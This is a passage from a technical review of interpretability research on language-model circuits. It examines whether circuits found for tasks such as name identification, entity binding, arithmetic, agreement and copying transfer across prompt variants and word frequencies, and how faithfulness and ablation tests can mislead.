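The circuit still gives the right answer on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. But it outperforms the full model by so much on these prompts that it can't be an accurate description of what the full model does on them.

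Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the test, which ablates every connection outside the circuit. On ordinary prompts, the heads that detect repeated names need input only from the second "John", so the original circuit leaves out the connections from other words. With those connections ablated, the heads can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit always suppresses "John". In the full model, one of the heads that suppress repeated names divides its attention about equally between the two names.

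They then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These circuits contained all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections for each extra "Mary". Their faithfulness was just under 0.8. The model therefore uses the same components on the harder prompts, but does worse because the extra connections sometimes make it suppress the right name.

However, two prompts can use the same components in different ways. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from single prompts, along with the signals that components send each other. The IOI circuits formed distinct clusters, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. When the task was given in four languages, the model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one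 language. A list of components would not show these differences in encoding format.

### One circuit for two tasks

Circuit discovery normally averages over all the prompts in a dataset, which makes sense only if the model handles them all in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the model handles them differently. Their circuits consist of *edges*, connections between attention heads and MLP layers. They estimated each edge's effect on each answer in much the same way as the researchers who compared image and text circuits. They then averaged these scores over the prompts and kept the top 5% of edges.

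In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers found one circuit for adding two numbers, one for entity binding, and one for a dataset split equally between the two kinds of prompt.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The negative score means the arithmetic circuit does worse at entity binding than a model with every component ablated. Each task's circuit fails on the other task, but the circuit from the mixed dataset works on both. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. The mixed-dataset circuit is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits rather than a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

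A small example shows why faithfulness can't reveal this. Suppose arithmetic prompts depend on three edges and entity-binding prompts on three others, and each edge scores 1 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest. In the mixed dataset, all six edges average 0.5, so a six-edge circuit includes them all. Its faithfulness is 100% on both kinds of prompt because it contains every edge that either kind depends on. Faithfulness shows that a circuit contains enough components to reproduce the answers, but not that the model uses those components together on any one prompt. A probe trained on pooled data has a similar weakness because it can combine the directions of several codes.

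A circuit can also have high faithfulness while missing a mechanism. Suppose only 5% of the prompts involve entity binding. An edge with an effect of 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest has an average effect of 0.05, so it may rank below edges with a small effect on every prompt. A circuit without the binding edges would fail on those prompts but could still reach 95% faithfulness on the whole dataset, well above the 80% that researchers usually require.

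Mixed datasets don't always produce combined circuits. With a cruder estimate of the edges' effects, the circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mixing can happen unnoticed, not that it always happens.

### 136 pairs of variants

To see whether this could also happen within a single task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. Two variants in a pair differ in one respect, such as the number of boxes, the word order, or whether people have names or letters. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variant in the pair, using three models. For a circuit from variant A tested on variant B, they calculated

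shortfall = faithfulness of B's own circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the variation they expected from a different sample of test prompts, typically about 0.06.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
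| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest shortfalls is in entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, where the prompt lists the contents of eight boxes and ends with a question about one of them. On questions about the eighth box, the eighth-box circuit has a faithfulness of 0.93, while the first-box circuit has only 0.27. The first-box circuit scores 0.80 on questions about the first box and at least 0.68 on questions about boxes two to seven, so most of the drop comes at the eighth box. The eighth-box circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first box, so transfer between the two works in only one direction.

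A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that do not transfer in either direction as the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, these include IOI with ordinary names and IOI with labels such as "Person X".

The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The rule also counts very small shortfalls when scores vary little between samples. Two of the five pairs count as one-way for this reason, although no shortfall among the five is larger than about 0.03. In three of the seven pairs that transfer neither way, the smaller shortfall is below 0.08.

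The rule also counts a score above 1 as a success. The eighth-box circuit's 1.22 is about as far from the full model as the first-box circuit's 0.80, by the standard Nainani and colleagues used. Some apparent transfers may therefore be side effects of ablation, like the original IOI circuit's success with repeated names. These problems don't account for a drop from 0.93 to 0.27, but they do make the proportion of pairs that transfer approximate.

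Comparing the circuits' edges is less informative than testing whether the circuits transfer. Rai and colleagues found that the median edge overlap between two circuits was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. But two circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58, so most of the mismatch arises even when the task stays the same.

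Overlap also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When circuits were built from attention heads and whole MLP layers, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up 89% of a typical prompt's circuit. But ablating these components harmed the task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit did. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their task, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Two variants can therefore share heads and MLP layers because the model uses those parts for almost everything.

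### Why position matters in entity binding

Models may find the right item in different ways depending on where it is in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified three kinds of pointer that a model can use, and designed pairs of prompts to distinguish them. Each prompt lists who loves what and ends with a question:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question about |
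|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | Tim |
| Prompt 2 | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | Ann |

The researchers ran the model on prompt 1 but replaced the activation at the last token with the one from prompt 2. Without this change, the model answers "tea". If the copied activation contains a *positional* pointer to the second pair, the answer becomes "jam". If it contains a *lexical* pointer, which specifies the person in the question, the answer becomes Ann's drink in prompt 1, "ale". If it contains a *reflexive* pointer, which points directly to the answer of prompt 2, the answer becomes "pie".

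In a small Gemma 2 model with lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer alone determined the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were items close to the position it indicated. The lexical and reflexive pointers mattered more there. Their relative importance depended on word order, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store information about Tim at "tea" but can't store information about tea at "Tim", so a question about who loves tea requires a reflexive pointer.

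The researchers combined the three pointers in a formula for the score of item i:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the list positions that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σ is larger when p is in the middle of the list. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w₂ and w₃ vary with position. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. Using an exact positional pointer alone gave 0.44.

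This looks like a real change in encoding format. The activation specifies which item the question is about by position in some cases and by identity in others. A tool that reads only the positional pointer would work well at the ends of a long list and poorly in the middle.

However, it doesn't explain the pattern Rai and colleagues found. If the model uses a positional pointer for both the first and last boxes, the first-box circuit should work better on the last box than on the middle ones, but it works worst there. The three-pointer pattern becomes stronger as lists get longer, so it may be weak with only eight boxes. The model might also use different components to point to the start and end of a list.

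### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which sorts prompts into groups before averaging and then finds a separate circuit for each group. For each prompt, they list the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total effect. They compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar lists. The method doesn't use task or variant labels.

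On datasets that mixed several tasks, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, for example, it divided a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences into seven groups, and each group's circuit worked mainly on that group's task. When the researchers split the same prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and its circuit worked on both, so measuring faithfulness again did not reveal the mixture.

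Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that transfer neither way, the method mostly put the two variants in different groups. The groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of these pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups by hand, because the method's automatic setting typically produced ten groups for datasets with only two or three variants.

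A clean division between prompts doesn't prove that the model handles them with different mechanisms. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums such as "10 + 50 =" from questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", but the circuits for these two variants are almost interchangeable, with a shortfall of 0.03 in one direction and none in the other. The clustering may pick up differences in how the model reads the prompt that hardly affect the answer. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses that researchers must test by checking which prompts each circuit explains.

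### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Both of those variants use digits, and Llama solves nearly all of their problems, but problems with numbers written as words are much harder. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and written out in English, Spanish and Italian. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

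For each problem, the researchers made a version with plus and minus exchanged, such as 44 − 22 for 44 + 22. They recorded the model's answer to each version and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original over its answer to the exchanged version. Using the model's own answers matters when it is usually wrong, because using the correct answers would identify neurons that could produce them rather than the neurons the model uses. The *numeric circuit* is the 1% of neurons with the highest average contribution on problems written in digits. A problem's *loading* is the total contribution of these neurons on that problem.

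Of the three languages, English shared the most neurons with the numeric circuit, followed by Spanish and then Italian. Accuracy followed the same order. Models with more overlap in English tended to be more accurate in English (correlation of 0.75). The same was true in Spanish, but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

Loading also predicted which individual problems a model would solve. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. When loading was low, the models almost never gave the right answer. When it was high, they were more likely to succeed but still often failed, so loading predicts failure more reliably than success. This makes sense if a model needs the circuit but can also go wrong elsewhere, for example when it reads the number words. But part of the asymmetry comes from the difficulty of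 the problems. A typical model fails 93% of the Italian ones, so failure there is easy to predict without looking at the circuit, and the result is more informative in English.

A direct intervention supports the estimates. The researchers ran each model on the version of the problem with the opposite sign, but replaced the numeric circuit's activations with those from the original problem. The more this moved the model's preference back towards its original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The relationship was much weaker when they replaced the activations of random neurons instead.

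A model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler practical warning signal than loading. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as loading did in English (12% and 11%), and more in Spanish (20% and 5%) and Italian (11% and 6%). Loading still added information in all three languages, and it predicted correctness at least as well as probes trained to do so on problems written in digits.

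These failures differ from those in entity binding, where the model usually answers correctly and only the circuit fails. When a model gets "forty-four plus twenty-two" wrong without using its numeric circuit, it may never have computed the sum, in which case the sum isn't represented in any format. A new probe for the correct sum, fitted on the verbal problems that the model gets wrong, could test this.

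### An agreement circuit that transfers

Some circuits keep working when the sentence changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model Pythia-1b matches a verb to its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". It describes a circuit of just 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number (singular or plural), the head carries that information to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons there promote or suppress the verb forms.

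To test the circuit, they ran the model on a singular sentence but gave the circuit its activations from the plural version. Let G be the log-probability of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. The circuit's *sufficiency* is

sufficiency = (G for singular − G after the swap) / (G for singular − G for plural)

In the original sentence type, G was 3.48 for singular subjects and −3.48 for plural ones, a difference of 6.96. Swapping the circuit's activations changed G from 3.48 to −2.30, which is 83% of that difference. The researchers then tested the same circuit on other sentences.

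| Type of sentence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase before the verb (original) | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb before the verb | 42% |

The circuit also worked with new nouns and verbs, and with longer phrases before the verb. This test is less demanding than the one Rai and colleagues used, because the rest of the model keeps running normally. It shows that the circuit largely controls the choice of verb, but not that the circuit would be enough on its own.

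Another experiment gives more direct evidence for a fixed code. Yao and colleagues took the circuit's activations from one type of sentence and inserted them into another. Among the three types with a phrase or clause before the verb, sufficiency was between 72% and 97%, so later components could use the number information even though it came from a different construction. Activations from the simplest sentences worked less well in the other types, with sufficiency of 53% to 59%, although transfer in the opposite direction worked well.

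With an adverb before the verb, the swap reduced the model's preference for the singular verb but no longer reversed it. The researchers suggest that the last eight neurons may be specific to predictions that directly follow a noun phrase. If so, the head might still deliver the subject's number in the same format, and other neurons might use it to determine the verb's form. They propose keeping the earlier parts of the circuit fixed and searching for those neurons.

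## Circuits for common and rare words

Rai and colleagues changed the wording or layout of a task and found that circuits did not transfer between some variants. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) made a subtler change, keeping a copying task and its layout fixed but using rarer words. They found different circuits for common and rare words but concluded that the circuits carry out the same computation. Most of their evidence supports this, although two of the tests are weaker than they first appear.

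### One task, four frequency bands

Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target, just as D comes next in "A B C D … A B C". An induction circuit can solve this by copying the word that followed the earlier "C".

The researchers counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. They defined four frequency bands, centered on about 2.4 occurrences per million tokens for the rarest words and about 100 for the most common. Rare words tend to be longer, so the researchers gave each band 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. Each prompt used words from a single band, except in a control condition that drew words from all four bands, weighted by frequency.

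They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. For each model and condition, they searched for a circuit three times, sampling new words each time, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest model copied correctly only 30% of the time in the rarest band and 67% in the most common.

Their search method, ACDC, is a greedy pruning algorithm. It starts with every connection between attention heads and MLP layers and tests them one at a time. It tests a connection by replacing the activation passing along it with one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If this changes the model's output by less than a threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections are the circuit.

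### Signs of specialization

Overlap is again the share of two circuits' combined connections that both contain.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Connections, rarest words | Connections, most common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 389 | 419 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 1,451 | 1,331 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 3,976 | 3,296 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 967 | 847 |
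| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 2,567 | 2,024 |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, a statistically reliable difference in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for the rarest words were bigger than those for the most common, though not significantly so after correction for multiple tests. Circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than in the other direction. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. This suggests that the model has extra circuitry for rare words.

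Repeated searches within a band provide the baseline for such comparisons. In the 1.4B model, two circuits for the same band have a mismatch of 1 − 0.385 = 0.615, compared with 0.634 for different bands. About 97% of the mismatch between bands therefore arises without any change of band. In the other models, the figure is between 86% and 98%. New words are not the only cause of the mismatch within a band, because the algorithm can return a slightly different circuit even from the same data and random seed.

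Only 1–2% of the connections that appear in a single condition recur in all three searches for that condition, compared with 57–82% of the connections that all five conditions share. Yet a circuit from one search reaches 99–102% of its original accuracy on the words from another search of the same band.

### How one computation yields different circuits

Redundancy in the model can explain this. Suppose a model can copy a word by route A or route B, and either route alone is nearly enough. The pruning algorithm tests A first, with a threshold of 0.10 on the change in output.

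| Step | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | change of 0.09, so delete A | change of 0.11, so keep A |
| Remove B | large change, so keep B | change of 0.09, so delete B |
| Circuit | B only | A only |

The two circuits do not overlap, even though the model uses both routes for both kinds of word and either circuit would work on either kind. Once the algorithm has deleted one route, it has to keep the other, and it never revisits the deletion. If removing B had also changed the output by 0.11 on rare words, the algorithm would have kept both routes in the circuit for rare words.

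Makou and colleagues checked whether the band-specific connections are borderline cases of this kind by ranking all connections with a second method, which estimates importance from gradients. Keeping only as many top-ranked connections as ACDC kept would leave out 59–84% of the connections unique to one condition, but only 20–32% of those shared by all five.

### Testing the circuits on other bands

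The next test started from a strict core of connections found in all five conditions. The researchers report that adding a band's specific connections to this core helped other bands 81–97% as much as that band. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the same band and 73.3 on the others, compared with about 1 point for random connections.

However, the added set apparently included everything in the circuit outside the core, not just the connections unique to one band. In all five models, the gain on the same band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, and the researchers find elsewhere that connections unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The result is better read as showing that whole circuits transfer between bands, with an average loss of 1.6 to 2.9 points.

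That average does not show that circuits transfer less well from common words to rare words than the other way around. Rare words are harder for every circuit, so common-word circuits should be compared with circuits found on the same rare words. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the two rarer bands average 82.9% on their own words, and the common-word circuits score 11 points lower on those words. The shortfall is 4 to 9 points in the 160M, 410M and 1B models, while circuits from the rarer bands lose at most 2 points on common words. This resembles the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found. It may simply be because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain more of the connections that help on any input.

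A looser core, made up of the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. It recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70M parameters. The strict core, which requires a connection to appear in all five conditions, recovered 71% in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. When a model has more redundant routes, the algorithm is more likely to miss a useful connection in one condition, which excludes it from the strict core.

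The researchers also ran a model on one prompt, replaced its activation at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so 96–99% of the time, and activations from another band worked as well as activations from the same band.

This test is fairly easy to pass because the results come from the layer where the exchange worked best. In the three smallest models, that was the last layer, after which this activation alone determines the output, so the exchange would have succeeded however differently the model had processed common and rare words. In the two largest models, only two layers came after the exchange. The test therefore shows at most that the final layers handle an answer the same way for common and rare words. Exchanges in the middle layers would be more informative.

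The small average advantage on a circuit's own band was statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the way they ablated connections, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. But zeroing cut the accuracy of the three largest models to below 0.4%, which left almost nothing to compare. When they replaced activations with their averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but no longer significant. A small amount of the specialization may therefore be real.

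### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit's score depends on what the researcher leaves intact during the test. Suppose a circuit contains just one connection, from head A to head B:

| Connection | In the circuit? | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A → head B | yes | intact | intact |
| Head A → MLP C | no | ablated | intact |
| Head A → output | no | ablated | intact |
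| Head D → output | no | ablated | ablated |

An *edge-level* test keeps only the selected connections. A *source-level* test keeps all outgoing connections from any component that has at least one selected connection. The algorithm never selected head A's direct connection to the output. If most of head A's effect goes through that connection, the circuit will fail the edge-level test but pass the source-level test.

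In the 1.4B model, the strict core scored 12.4% at edge level and 97.4% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. Larger models have more connections for a source-level test to restore. Each component averages about 200 outgoing connections in the 1.4B model and about 24 in the 70M model.

Source-level scores also make circuits harder to tell apart, because two circuits that contain different connections from the same heads are identical in the test. Circuits defined as sets of whole components, such as the image and text circuits of Nikankin and colleagues, have the same limitation.

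### A control with two routes

To check that the transfer tests could detect specialization where it existed, Makou and colleagues trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under the first rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the context and look up the last token in a table memorized during training.

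Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers destroyed copying but not recall, while ablating the MLPs destroyed recall but not copying. These six models therefore used separate routes for copying and recall. The researchers established this without using any discovered circuit.

They then ran the same circuit search on the six models. Circuits found on one sample of a rule kept 99.9% of their accuracy on another sample of that rule. Transfer efficiency between rules was about −0.06, meaning connections added for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. Circuit overlap was 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules, compared with the 0.14 that circuit size alone would give.

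The control shows that the tests can detect a complete split between two mechanisms, but not that they can detect a partial one, such as a few extra heads that help only with rare words.

### Subject–verb agreement

The researchers repeated the main analyses on prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They compared three bands of noun frequency, matched for word length. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits had an advantage of 0.2 to 1.9 points on their own band, but it was significant only in the 410M model.

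The apparent signs of specialization did not carry over. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in the 160M model they were smaller (92 connections, compared with 109 for common nouns). The lopsided transfer reversed in four of the five models, which supports the view that the lopsidedness in copying came from circuit size rather than a general property of rare words.

### Equivalent circuits in other studies

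Other researchers have found several circuits for one behavior without varying word frequency. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found multiple circuits that perfectly reproduced the behavior of small networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a circuit of just three connections that completes IOI prompts with 86.7% accuracy. The researchers also found working circuits without any of the three when they searched separately for each order of names in the prompts, even though removing these connections from other IOI circuits had cut average accuracy to 52.3%.

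The same redundancy appears among individual neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

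However, circuits that look different are not always equivalent. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in the analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, including the ablation method, the performance measure and the threshold. Among 7,561 resulting circuits, the median overlap between pairs was only 4%. About 48% placed the behavior mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones.

These circuits also disagreed with one another about 40% of the time, and their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015. Kappa alone is weak evidence that the circuits behaved differently, because it was also near zero for repeated searches within a band in the copying task, where the circuits were mostly right and made different occasional errors. The 40% disagreement is stronger evidence, because circuits for the copying task in the four larger models disagreed on only 7–22%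 of examples.

The two studies' results may differ because Makou and colleagues used one search method and checked that every circuit kept most of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections out of 32,491. Claims that circuits are equivalent therefore need a transfer test as much as claims that they are specialized.

### Differences the circuits cannot show

The transfer test can miss very small effects. The researchers estimate that it had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The models are also small, and both tasks are simple. Larger models might have more specialized mechanisms, or more redundant routes that make circuits look different.

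Each connection in the circuits also has a single setting for the whole prompt, so the search would not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions. The researchers separately estimated each connection's importance at each position and found slight but consistent differences between bands, but they did not test whether these differences affect the answers.

A more important gap for the fixed-code assumption is that a connection specifies which component receives another's output but not which vector it receives. The same connection could carry the same content in different directions for common and rare words, or in a more concentrated form, like the activations Jin and colleagues found on hard inputs. Franco and colleagues found that the same heads can receive different signals on different IOI prompts. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that additional neurons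 are influential for rare tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. These neurons are scattered through the MLP layers rather than grouped into a module, so a circuit that treats each MLP layer as one unit would not reveal them.

In the copying task, the researchers converted each layer's activation directly into a prediction and recorded the layer at which it settled on the model's final answer. In all five models, this layer was later for the rarest words than for the most common. In the 1.4B model, the delay was about seven of the 24 layers, or five with a version of the method calibrated for each layer. A next-word probe fitted on common words in a layer between the two settling points might therefore fail on rare words. Refitting it on rare words would show whether that layer already contained the answer in another format or the model had not yet computed it.
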